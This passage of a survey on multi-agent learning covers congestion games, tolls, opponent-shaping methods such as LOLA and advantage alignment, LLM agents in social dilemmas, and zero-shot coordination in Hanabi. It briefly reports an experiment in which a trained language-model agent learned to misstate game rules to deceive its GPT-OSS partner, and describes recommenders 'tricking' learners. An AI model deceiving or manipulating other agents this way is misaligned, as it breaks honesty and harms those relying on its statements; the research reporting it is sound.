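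With costs of xᵖ, the limit on a is 2ᵖ⁺¹/p, and the ratio to the optimum approaches 2ᵖ as a grows, or 16 for p = 4. Traffic on two identical roads swings regularly, but Piliouras and colleagues also show that traffic can become chaotic when drivers follow ordinary gradient descent on two roads with different costs.

This is consistent with Roughgarden's argument, because the swinging drivers have high regret. At a = 6 their average travel time is 0.87, whereas a driver who stayed on either road would have averaged 0.5. A learner can avoid this by taking smaller steps, but Piliouras and colleagues estimate that the number of rounds needed then grows as m²ᵖ for m routes, which is on the order of a hundred million for ten routes and p = 4.

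They also construct learners without regret that play a strictly inferior action in every round. These learners are contrived, but they show that low regret alone does not make an agent sensible. The classical bounds still hold when costs have the required form and the agents have reached low regret. The bounds don't predict how a particular learner will behave, or whether it will reach low regret soon enough to be useful.

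### The Price of Learning

Michailidis and colleagues measure how inefficient a group of agents is while it is still learning. Their Price of Learning is the expected total cost of the agents' policies at a given step, divided by the lowest possible total cost. They simulated 200 Q-learners, half from each of two starting points, for 10,000 steps and repeated each setting 40 times. Exploration declined over time, and the two halves could learn at different speeds.

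One network was a version of Braess's with two starting points. Michailidis and colleagues report a total equilibrium cost of 300 before the crossing opens and 400 afterwards, with an optimum of 300 in both cases. When all agents learned at the same rate, their total cost ended between 300 and 400. When half learned up to five times as fast as the rest, the faster learners had persistently shorter trips, but the Price of Learning was about the same. The exact values are less certain than this pattern, because the printed road costs would give an optimum of 350 before the crossing opens.

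The other network was a simplified Amsterdam metro in three versions, before the North–South line opened in 2018, after it opened, and with a hypothetical further line. The price of anarchy was 1 in all three, so an analysis of equilibria alone would show no loss. Total cost at equilibrium fell from 9,700 to 7,349 and then to 6,648. However, the learners took time to reach equilibrium. When half of them learned five times as fast as the other half, the Price of Learning stayed well above 1 for thousands of steps. With the hypothetical line, it was still above 1 at the end for some combinations of learning rates. The measure also counts trips that agents chose at random to explore, so it does not isolate the cost of independent learning.

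### Charging agents for the harm they do

A marginal-cost toll makes each agent pay for the delay it causes others. On Pigou's narrow road, an extra driver slows the share x of drivers already using it, so the toll should be worth x hours. Each driver on that road then spends x hours travelling and pays a toll worth another x hours. Drivers are indifferent between the two roads when 2x = 1, so half of them take each road and the average trip falls to ¾ of an hour.

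The toll alone leaves drivers no better off. Those on the wide road still need an hour, and those on the narrow road spend half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour. The whole gain is the toll revenue, worth a quarter of an hour per driver across both roads. If the operator returns it equally to all drivers, each driver's cost falls from one hour to three quarters of an hour.

A fixed toll of ½ achieves the same result, and it need not be exact. With a fixed toll t between 0 and 1, the average trip takes 1 − t + t² hours. A toll of ¼ saves three quarters as much time as the best toll. A toll of 1 empties the narrow road and brings the average back to an hour. A toll that varies with traffic can make traffic unstable when learners react strongly. On the two identical roads above, charging x on each road doubles the difference in cost that drivers respond to, so a rises from 3 to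 6 and traffic starts to swing between the roads.

A toll operator must know how steeply delay rises with use, how much money agents' time is worth to them, and who used which road. It also needs the power to charge those users. Carissimo and colleagues note that real road pricing works mostly by reducing the number of trips, which depends on good public transport, and that it burdens rich and poor drivers unequally.

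A developer that writes the agents' rewards can change their incentives without using money. A difference reward gives each agent the group's result minus what the result would have been without that agent. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed this for learning agents, and Piliouras and colleagues note that economists use the same quantity under another name. With 100 cars and k of them on Pigou's narrow road, removing a car from that road lowers the total travel time by (2k − 1)/100 hours, and removing one from the wide road lowers it by 1 hour. A car on the wide road therefore gets a reward of −1. It would get −1.01 if it became the 51st car on the narrow road, so it stays where it is. The 50th car on the narrow road gets −0.99, so it also has no reason to switch.

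An agent's difference reward is the group's result minus what the result would have been without that agent. The agent cannot affect the second quantity, so when it alone changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as the group's result. The group's result is therefore a potential, which rules out cycles but not a poor equilibrium. Difference rewards would not bring the agents in the climbing game closer to the best joint action, because both already receive the group's payoff.

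To calculate a difference reward, the developer has to estimate what would have happened without each agent, usually with a model or simulator. The developer also needs control over how every agent learns. A company can impose difference rewards on its own delivery robots, but not on a competitor's.

### Payments between agents

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle externalities by bargaining if it is clear who has the right to decide and if bargaining costs little. Suppose an agent can choose X, which is worth 0.6 to itself and 0.1 to its neighbour, or Y, which is worth 0.4 and 0.8. Without bargaining, it chooses X, for a total of 0.7 instead of 1.2. If the neighbour pays it between 0.2 and 0.7 to choose Y, both are better off. If the neighbour instead had the right to forbid X, the agent would offer at most 0.2 for permission and the neighbour would want at least 0.7,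 so the agent would still choose Y. The right to decide affects who pays, but not which action they agree on.

Learning agents may not know these values in advance. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, considers one party that can pay, such as an insurer, and one that acts, such as its client. At every step, the payer offers an amount for each possible action. The other party then acts, which affects both parties' rewards and the next state. The payer first estimates which payments will induce which actions, then sets payments to steer the other party towards the greatest total welfare. Helou shows that the average shortfall from that maximum tends to zero, provided the acting party explores enough and its own regret stays limited.

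The payer needs the initial phase because a learner's first response is unreliable. In the example above, an offer of 0.3 is enough, but an agent that has rarely tried Y may refuse the offer for some time. A payer that gave up too soon would wrongly conclude that 0.3 was too little. An agent that understood the procedure could also refuse on purpose to get higher payments later.

Helou reports that Scheid and colleagues proved in 2024 that two learners may be unable to reach the best total outcome without property rights, and that suitable payments between them restore Coase's result. The parties need rights that someone will enforce, a means of payment and a way to observe each other's actions, but they don't need a central authority that knows everyone's costs. Bargaining is practical between two parties, but among 100 drivers who all delay one another it could require 9,900 separate payments.

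### Steering by recommendation

Carissimo and colleagues tried to influence agents on Braess's network without payments or changes to the roads. Before each trip, a recommender shows every driver a signal, such as a colour. Each driver is a Q-learner that keeps separate estimates for each signal. If a driver's estimates are highest for the upper route under blue and for crossing under red, the recommender can send that driver along the upper route by showing blue.

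After the trip, the driver updates only its estimates for the signal it saw, so the recommender has to plan for what the driver will learn. If several signals would make the driver take a route that is good for the group, the recommender shows the one that will most improve the driver's estimate of that route. If every signal would make the driver cross, the recommender shows the one that will most lower its estimate of crossing. A signal that never changes has no effect, because the driver then learns as it would without signals.

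The experiments tested groups of 100 to 900 drivers with 3 to 93 signals, for 10,000 steps and 40 runs per setting. Average trips came very close to the optimum of 1.5 hours with 93 well-chosen signals, but with three they were about as long as with none. Random signals produced worse results than no signals.

The recommender cannot control roads, rewards or choices, but it needs a great deal of information: every driver's current estimates and the best routes for the group. It also relies on weaknesses in how the drivers learn. Carissimo and colleagues describe the method as "tricking" drivers into rating the crossing worse than it is, and warn that a recommender could steer people towards other ends in the same way. A driver that ignored the colours could cross and arrive in about an hour while the rest took an hour and a half. Better learners would therefore be harder to steer, and Carissimo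 and colleagues suspect that no-regret learners could not be steered this way at all.

### Learning rules that need no payments

Independent learners can in principle reach the highest total reward without tolls, transfers or signals, if they all follow a suitable rule. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, examine one such rule. Each agent sees only its own actions and rewards, remembers a usual action and a usual reward, and is either content or discontent. With rewards u between 0 and 1 and a small number ε, the rule works as follows:

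1. A content agent repeats its usual action. With the tiny probability εᶜ it tries another, where c is at least the number of agents.
2. If its action and reward are the usual ones, it stays content.
3. Otherwise the new action and reward become its usual ones. It is then content with probability ε¹⁻ᵘ, and otherwise discontent.
4. A discontent agent chooses at random and then applies step 3.

An agent with a high reward is more likely to become content, so the group is most likely to settle where the sum of its rewards is highest. A single experiment is enough to unsettle the group wherever it has settled. As ε shrinks, the agents therefore spend nearly all their time where that sum is highest. This works in games that Shah and Marden call interdependent, where any part of the group can always affect the reward of an agent outside that part.

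The example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 0.8 while its partner gets 0. With ε at one in a million and c = 2, the pair would spend about 89% of its time cooperating. But the guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest, because the pair would need more than a million rounds to settle for the first time, and if it settled on the wrong outcome it would stay there for about half a trillion rounds.

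It also fails if a single agent does not follow the rule. A confused agent, which always acts at random, keeps all the others discontent, so the group tries every combination of actions equally often. A stubborn agent, which never changes its action, can cause failure even when that action is its part in the best outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one agent always cooperates, the other learns to defect.

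The damage can be greater with three agents. In one of Shah and Marden's games, the best outcome gives the agents rewards of 0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the third agent stubbornly keeps to its part in that outcome, the second agent can no longer affect the first agent's reward. The first agent then switches to an action that raises its own reward from 0 to 0.1 and cuts the second agent's from 0.9 to 0.1, so the total falls from 1.0 to 0.2.

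No other rule based only on an agent's own actions and rewards can avoid this in every game. Shah and Marden compare the game with a second one in which the second agent gets nothing at the outcome that was best in the first. The first agent should now switch, but it sees the same rewards as before, 0 for one action and 0.1 for the other. It cannot tell which game it is in, so no rule of this kind can choose correctly in both.

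A selfish agent can also exploit a rule that always leads to the highest total reward by following the rule but feeding it false rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one agent enters 0.02 when it received 0.5 and 0.9 when it received 0.8, mutual cooperation counts as 0.52 in total and that agent's lone defection counts as 0.9, so the rule leads the pair to the defection. Shah and Marden use this trick to prove that for every rule of this kind, there is a game in which some agent has a reason to depart from it. They suggest that robust rules may require agents to communicate, which could help them detect an agent that deviates.

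### Language models that share a fishery

When agents share a stock, the harm that taking too much does to others appears only in later rounds. Suppose six agents fish the same waters, and a tonne of fish left behind grows to 1.5 tonnes by the next round. The group gains half a tonne by leaving it, but the agent that does so can expect to catch only a sixth of the 1.5 tonnes, or a quarter of a tonne, so it does better to take the whole tonne now. An agent that owned the waters would wait, which is why fishing quotas and other property rights can help.

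Chopra (2026), in *Intelligence is in the Interaction*, tested AI agents in Fishbanks, a game in which teams run competing fishing companies. Human teams at MIT have played it for over thirty years, and typically destroy the fish population within five or six rounds. Chopra used six identical agents, each trying to maximise its own catch over 35 rounds. In one version, the agents told their neighbours what they had decided and why. In the other, they also shared statements of how they would adjust their fishing if conditions changed, and a program alongside each agent combined these statements before the agent's next decision.

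Both groups immediately overfished and drove the fish population from about 2,500 to under 200. The agents that shared only decisions and reasons then cut back at different times, so some kept catching the fish that others had spared, and the population remained at 29. The agents that shared conditional plans cut back together, and the population recovered to 701. They caught 4,480 fish and earned $44,100, compared with 3,454 fish and $25,324 for the other group.

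Chopra concludes that better interaction solves such problems and better reasoning does not. The experiment supports only part of this. It did not compare stronger and weaker reasoners, and Chopra's own project developed the program that combined the plans. The agents with the program also overfished at first, and the recovered population was little more than a quarter of its original size. The program improved the timing of their restraint, but each agent still had the same reason to take fish that the others had left.

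## Learning methods that anticipate how other agents will change

Tolls and transfers change what an agent gains from an action. An agent can also influence a partner through its own behaviour, if the partner learns from their encounters. An independent learner overlooks this because of the strategic assumption, which treats the partner's policy as fixed. Researchers have moved away from that assumption in three steps:

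- Opponent modelling estimates what the other agents do now, usually by fitting a policy to their past actions.
- Look-ahead predicts how their next learning step will change their policies, and responds to the predicted policies.
- Opponent shaping also considers how the agent's own choices affect that learning step, so that the agent can steer it.

The word "opponent" is a habit of the field and includes partners with shared interests.

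Suppose agent 1 chooses a number x, agent 2 chooses a number y, and their payoffs are

V₁ = −x²/2 + y

V₂ = −y²/2 + xy.

Agent 1 chooses x, and its payoff rises with y and falls as x moves away from 0. Agent 2 chooses y, and its payoff is highest when y equals x. If both chose 1, each would get 0.5. But naive learners follow the slopes of their own payoffs. Agent 1's slope is −x, so it lowers x to 0, agent 2 lowers y to match, and both payoffs end at 0.

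Agent 1 gains only by recognising that y follows x. Its slope is −x whatever y is, so a perfect model of agent 2 would not help, and neither would predicting the next value of y if agent 1 took that value as given.

### Deriving LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this idea into a learning rule known as LOLA. Agent 1 expects agent 2 to take one naive learning step of size h. Instead of climbing V₁(x, y), it climbs

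V₁(x, y + h·dV₂/dy).

In the example, dV₂/dy is x − y, so agent 1 performs gradient ascent on −x²/2 + (1 − h)y + hx. The slope in x is now h − x, so x settles at h. With h = 1, agent 1 chooses 1, a naive partner also moves to 1, and both get 0.5.

For small steps, the slope that a full look-ahead learner follows has three parts in any game of this kind:

dV₁/dx + h·(dV₁/dy)·(d²V₂/dx dy) + h·(dV₂/dy)·(d²V₁/dx dy).

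The first part is the naive slope. The second is influence, the gain from changing the direction in which agent 2 learns. The third is prediction, the adjustment agent 1 should make because y is about to change.

If both agents use the full rule with h = 1, each wrongly takes the other for a naive learner. Agent 1 holds x at 1 and waits for y to rise. Agent 2 expects x to fall back to 0, so it keeps y at 0. The payoffs are (−0.5, 0), which is worse for agent 1 than naive learning. LOLA allows for changes in the other agent's policy but still assumes that the agent's learning rule is fixed. The mistake matters less if the agents look only a short way ahead. At h = 0.1 the payoffs are about (0.085, 0.005), and agent 1 does worse than under naive learning only when h is above two thirds.

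The update that Foerster and colleagues used omits the prediction term, and they left the effect of including it to future work. In the example, the omission helps because agent 2 no longer expects x to fall. Agent 2 also cannot influence agent 1's learning, because y does not affect agent 1's slope. Agent 2 therefore learns naively, and the pair reaches (0.5, 0.5) even though both use LOLA.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

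The standard test of these methods is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A policy that remembers one round consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Two agents that both play tit-for-tat cooperate throughout, and neither gains by defecting if they give future rewards enough weight. Independent learners seldom reach this outcome. Defecting earns a higher reward against a partner that does not yet reciprocate, so each learner shifts towards defecting before the other has any reason to start reciprocating.

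In Foerster and colleagues' version, each agent gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. With exact gradients, the average payoffs per round to the agent named in each row were:

| | Partner learns naively | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA learner | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent did better by switching to LOLA, whichever learning rule its partner used, and pairs of LOLA learners mostly learned to play tit-for-tat. A second-order learner, which expects its partner to use LOLA, scored −1.17 against a LOLA learner, so anticipating LOLA gave it no advantage. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.17 when they had to estimate gradients from sampled games.

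The method weakened further in the Coin Game, a larger game in which two agents move around a grid and earn a point for any coin they collect. When one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Naive learners collected coins indiscriminately. About 80% of the coins that LOLA learners collected were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's policies from observed actions. Two networks with different weights can behave identically, so an agent cannot determine its partner's weights, which the next update will change, by watching it play.

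### Consistent learners and longer horizons

In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues call some of LOLA's behaviour "arrogant". A LOLA learner acts as though it can steer its partner without adapting to the partner's own steering. It may even leave a stable fixed point, a point to which naive learners would return after a small disturbance. The paper's alternative mixes LOLA with plain look-ahead and is guaranteed to converge to such points. This guarantee is a drawback in the example above, where the only stable fixed point has payoffs of (0, 0).

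A more direct fix is to make each learner's expectation of the other correct. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher et al., 2022) defines two update rules as consistent if each is the best look-ahead step given the other's actual update. One could try to reach consistency by adding levels, where each learner expects its partner to be one level below it. In the example, this works after a few levels. At h = 1, the agents return to (0, 0), which removes agent 1's loss. At h = ½, they settle at x = y = ¼, with payoffs of about (0.22, 0.03), while two ordinary full look-ahead learners would get (0.13, 0.09). Even with correct expectations, the agents do not reach the outcome where both get 0.5.

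In other games, adding levels makes the expectations worse. In one simple game with a look-ahead step of 1, Willi and colleagues found that the mismatch between expected and actual updates grew from 128 for LOLA to 131,072 at the sixth level. Their method, consistent LOLA (COLA), trains neural networks to satisfy both consistency conditions directly, and it reduced the mismatch almost to zero. It reached a near-optimal total payoff in the iterated prisoner's dilemma but did not find tit-for-tat. They also proved that consistent learners can still leave stable fixed points, so inconsistency was not the cause of that fault, although earlier researchers had suspected it was.

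LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. Suppose agent 2 in the example moves a tenth of the way towards x after each encounter. A LOLA learner with h = 0.1 chooses x = 0.1 and eventually gets 0.095 per encounter. If it held x at 1 instead, y would eventually reach 1 and agent 1 would get 0.5 per encounter. Starting from y = 0, however, its payoff would be negative at first, and its total payoff would not become positive until the 17th encounter.

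Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, optimises for such delayed gains. It treats a sequence of games as one long problem in which the partner updates its policy between games. An outer learner chooses the policy for each game and receives the total reward over the sequence. It learns by trial and error which behaviour leads to higher rewards in later games, so it does not need to differentiate the partner's learning rule. A later version, SHAPER, replaces the outer learner and the separate policy for each game with a single network whose memory carries over from game to game.

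### From extortion to cooperation

In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues proposed learning-aware policy gradients, which also train an agent over a period long enough to include many of its partner's updates. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) summarises Meulemans and colleagues' explanation of why selfish agents trained this way can learn to cooperate. The explanation begins with extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012.

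Take the first version of the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection 1. One extortion strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

- 11/13 after mutual cooperation
- 1/2 after its partner alone defected
- 7/26 after it alone defected
- 0 after mutual defection

In the long run, the extortioner's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as its partner's does, whatever the partner does. A partner that always cooperates gets 1.91, the most it can get, while the extortioner gets 3.73. A naive learner that adjusts its strategy to increase its own payoff will therefore tend to cooperate more and more.

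Two agents that both play this extortion strategy without learning end up in permanent mutual defection, because they can't both get three times as much above a payoff of 1 as the other. Meulemans and colleagues' argument depends on both agents continuing to learn. Each pushes the other to cooperate more, and their updates then reinforce the cooperation. Training must also include naive learners, because they give agents a reason to learn extortion instead of plain defection.

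Weis and colleagues found that this can happen without any special shaping algorithm. They trained small sequence models that could use the full history of a 100-round game to choose each move. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly drawn fixed policies, without being told which kind of partner it had. The agents learned to identify a partner and adapt to it within a game, which also made them open to extortion, and they eventually cooperated with each other. In ten runs per setting, agents trained only with another learner ended in mutual defection, as did agents that were told whom they were playing.

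One of the two training methods was an ordinary independent policy gradient. Its update rule still relied on the strategic assumption, but the policy it produced could respond to a changing partner. In this game, the choice of training partners determined whether the agents cooperated or defected. Weis and colleagues suggest that the result should extend to large language models, which also adapt within a conversation, but they did not test any.

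### Advantage alignment and language models

Advantage alignment, by Duque and colleagues (2025), makes shaping cheap enough for language models. A normal policy-gradient update depends on an action's advantage over the agent's average outcome. Advantage alignment replaces agent 1's advantage A₁ in round t with

A₁(t) + βγ·A₂(t)·Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k),

where the sum runs over earlier rounds k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1, and there has been one earlier round, in which agent 1's advantage was 2. An action that now costs agent 1 one point and gives agent 2 three counts as −1 + 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 3.86, so agent 1 becomes more likely to repeat it. If the earlier advantage was −2, the same action counts as −5.86. The update therefore trains an agent to return good and bad treatment.

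In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained several open language models naively in three games, including the iterated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the two actions. All of the models became greedy, even those that had started out more cooperative. In the most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and each player sees only its own half of the information that determines who values it more. The players exchange messages before claiming coins. Giving every coin to the player who values it more yields an average of 50 per player per round, while an even split yields 27.5.

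Using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, Piche and colleagues trained greedy agents on their own rewards, cooperators on the sum of both players' rewards, and a third group with advantage alignment. Their average rewards over eight runs were:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator with cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
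| Cooperator with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Aligned with aligned | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Aligned with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Aligned with cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The aligned agents gave up some of the gains from full cooperation in exchange for protection against greedy partners. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators.

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to maximise their own reward against a partner that did not learn. The agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, learned to misstate the rules about whose coins were worth more, and GPT-OSS accepted the false claims. The agent trained against a frozen aligned agent learned to cooperate, because its partner retaliated against greedy play.

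The training is fragile, however. Two of the eight aligned runs became greedy. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on a different model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs ended up producing malformed text. In another division game, rewards fell to the greedy level unless the agents also trained against older versions of themselves. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left the original advantage alignment out of its tournament because the method failed reproduction checks.

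*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the longer-horizon approach to Gemma-2-2b, a small language model. In each trial, a shaper and a naive learner played five games of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated after every game, and the shaper only after the whole trial. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's outcome and a count of all earlier outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners playing each other scored 1.00 each, while a shaper playing a naive learner scored 3.96 and the naive learner scored 0.10.

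The partner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. Its reward of 0.10 therefore reflects its own failure to learn as well as the shaper's skill, and a learner that explored more might have done better. The same method helped both agents in the stag hunt. Without a shaper, 90% of runs settled on hare and the agents averaged 1.30 each, but with one, every run settled on stag and both earned about 3.96. In a modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper brought about mutual cooperation, but only after the researchers had changed the payoffs so that this outcome gave the shaper its highest reward.

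### The price of anticipating others

Piche and colleagues rule out LOLA for language models because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. For two models with 7 billion parameters each, a full table of the second derivatives it uses would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. A program can avoid building the table by computing only its effect on one direction of change, but estimates of second derivatives from sampled games are still noisy. Advantage alignment and the longer-horizon methods avoid second derivatives, though they have other requirements:

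| Method | What the learner needs |
|---|---|
| LOLA | The partner's payoffs and learning rule, and its policy or a model fitted to its actions |
| Consistent LOLA | The partner's payoffs, parameters and gradients |
| M-FOS | The partner's policy in small games, or its rewards in the Coin Game, over many of its updates |
| SHAPER, learning-aware policy gradients | Its own history over many of the partner's updates |
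| Advantage alignment | The partner's advantages, during training only |

A developer that trains both agents can supply all of this, just as it can supply what a centralised critic needs, but a company whose agent interacts with a competitor's usually cannot.

Lee and colleagues tried to reduce these requirements by training a neural network to act as the learning rule. Their method, DUOS, changes an agent's policy after each match using only the agent's own payoffs and the play it observed. Training still takes a lot of computation, and a version trained only against copies of itself needed 256,000 simulated sequences of matches for the prisoner's dilemma alone. In a tournament of five games, DUOS had the highest average score, 0.815, ahead of SHAPER, M-FOS and naive learning. Scores in each game were scaled from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best. But in the Coin Game, the most complex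 of the five games, its rule turned into an ordinary policy gradient and it came third of five methods.

Shaping also becomes less attractive in a large group, because influencing a shared partner becomes a public good that each agent leaves to the others. In the opening example, suppose ten agents replace agent 1 and agent 2 matches y to the average of their choices. Each of the ten can move y only a tenth as much as agent 1 could, so LOLA learners with h = 1 each choose x = 0.1 and get 0.095. If all ten chose x = 1, each would get 0.5.

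The multi-agent version of advantage alignment in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) has another weakness. It adds a term for each other agent, so the computation grows only in proportion to their number, but it multiplies every term by the same sum of the agent's own past advantages. An agent that has suffered from one defector is therefore trained to withhold help from all the other agents.

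None of these methods inherently favours cooperation. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS agents eventually cooperated in 16.4% of rounds, while their partner cooperated in 92.9%. Against copies of themselves, which could resist exploitation, they cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. Freezing an agent's policy prevents others from steering its learning, but the GPT-OSS experiment showed that a frozen agent can still be exploited. The frozen aligned agent was safer because its policy included retaliation.

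Exploiters also do badly when they play each other. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight gains if the other swerves, but both do worst if neither swerves. SHAPER and M-FOS, which had trained only against naive learners, learned to go straight. When paired with copies of themselves, they had the lowest scores of any method, well below those of two naive learners.

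## Agents trained apart and their incompatible conventions

Two agents can fail to coordinate even when they have the same goal. Suppose one company trains a pair of cars together on a narrow road, and both learn to keep left, while another company's pair learns to keep right. Cars trained together always pass each other safely, but a car from one pair always blocks a car from the other.

In self-play, an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself. In cross-play, it meets partners from a separate training run. Let J(a, b) be the expected payoff when policy a plays the first role and policy b the second. If one training run produces the pair (a₁, b₁) and another produces (a₂, b₂), their self-play scores are J(a₁, b₁) and J(a₂, b₂), and their cross-play score is

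½ [J(a₁, b₂) + J(a₂, b₁)].

In the road example, both self-play scores are 1 and the cross-play score is 0. If many companies train pairs of cars and half of the pairs settle on each side, the average cross-play score is ½, the same as if each car chose a side at random. Each car has learned a best response to its training partner. It fails with cars that learned the other side because of the strategic assumption, which here is that every later partner follows the same policy as the training partner.

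Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, even if they have many equilibria, because an equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent. If the two players take their policies from different equilibria, both guarantees still hold, and since one player's gain is the other's loss, each gets exactly its equilibrium payoff. In a common-interest game, an equilibrium policy can earn a payoff of 1 with one partner and 0 with another. Hammond and colleagues add that there are often a vast number of incompatible solutions, especially when each agent sees only part of the situation. Agents then have to pass information through their actions, and any code works if both agents use it.

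### The lever game

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask which learning algorithm separate developers should adopt if their agents will have to cooperate with unfamiliar agents. In zero-shot coordination, the developers can agree on an algorithm but not on the policies it produces, and the agents have no time to learn about each other when they meet.

The simplest example is a game with ten levers, nine worth 1 and one worth 0.9. Two strangers each pull a lever without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, they receive its value. Otherwise, they get nothing.

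Suppose two agents are rewarded only if they pull the same one of ten levers, where nine levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. Self-play finds the highest joint payoff, so it settles on one of the nine. Those nine are interchangeable, so the choice among them depends on accidents of training. Two agents trained separately therefore match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 every time by both pulling the 0.9 lever, the only one they can single out without a shared convention. If all ten levers paid 1, they could expect only 0.1, so lowering one lever's payoff to 0.9 lets them earn nine times as much.

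Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, trains each agent to do well with a partner whose policy has been randomly relabelled. It chooses the policies π¹ and π² that maximise

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where the average runs over relabellings φ drawn with equal probability from Φ, the set of the game's symmetries. A symmetry renames states, observations and actions in a way that leaves every reward and probability unchanged. In the lever game, the symmetries are the 362,880 ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. An agent that always pulls one of these scores 1/9, because shuffling is equally likely to move its partner's choice to any of the nine. Shuffling never moves the odd lever, so choosing it scores 0.9. An agent that pulls the odd lever with probability p scores 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is highest at p = 1.

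In practice, the training program gives each agent its own random relabelling of the game in every episode. Hu and colleagues prove that if one developer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes the levers are unlabelled. If they were numbered, two strangers might both choose number one, just as people separated in a city may head for the same landmark.

A learner can miss the solution that this objective favours. When its partner pulls levers at random, the odd lever earns 0.09 on average and each of the others earns 0.1, so relative overgeneralisation occurs here too. The odd lever becomes the better choice only when the partner pulls it more than 11% of the time. Hu and colleagues' agents still learned to choose it.

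Other-Play also must be given a game's symmetries in advance. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that finding them is computationally hard. Even with a complete list, separately trained agents may fail to coordinate, because some games have several incompatible policies that are all optimal under Other-Play.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

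Researchers have mostly studied this problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, and can score up to 25 points. They see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on a limited supply of hints about colour or number. A hint can also carry a hidden meaning if both players know the convention.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds. The standard method was SAD, an existing algorithm. One variant also trained agents to predict whether a card was playable or could be discarded. Other-Play's symmetries were the 120 ways of renaming the five colours.

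| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Standard with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so the failures in cross-play can't be predicted from them. In one clash between standard agents, a hint about a particular colour meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second card" to the other. Other-Play removes codes that depend on a particular colour, but not codes in which every colour hint has the same hidden meaning, because renaming the colours leaves those unchanged. One Other-Play agent used all colour hints to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner for the best agent in its group. Card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play alone, apparently because it encouraged agents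 to rely on what hints reveal about the cards.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the other. On the same decks of cards, the Other-Play agent did better 15 times, worse three times and equally well twice. The Other-Play agent had also trained on card prediction, so the comparison does not separate the effect of that training from the effect of Other-Play.

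In the cooking game Overcooked, too, earlier researchers found that standard algorithms earned high scores in self-play but did very poorly with partners from other training runs, according to *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025).

### Using randomness to avoid arbitrary codes

Forkel and colleagues found that a standard training setting can remove much of this gap. Entropy regularisation rewards an agent for spreading its probability across several actions. They trained agents with an unusually large bonus for this, then had each agent always take its most probable action. One of their examples is a game with this shared payoff:

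| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| A plays 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| A plays 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, a pair learns to play either action 1 or action 2 and earns 2. If half of the pairs learn each, separately trained agents average 0 when they play together, although action 3 would guarantee them 1. Against a partner that acts at random, action 3 earns 1, while actions 1 and 2 each earn 1/3 on average. A large enough bonus therefore leads every run to prefer action 3. The averaging that causes relative overgeneralisation is useful here because it steers agents away from actions that work only with a familiar partner.

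Forkel and colleagues prove that, above some size of bonus, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof covers an idealised learner that follows exact gradients in infinitely small steps. In Hanabi, they tested independent PPO with four or five training runs per setting:

| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Large bonus: self-play | Large bonus: cross-play |
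|---|---|---|---|---|
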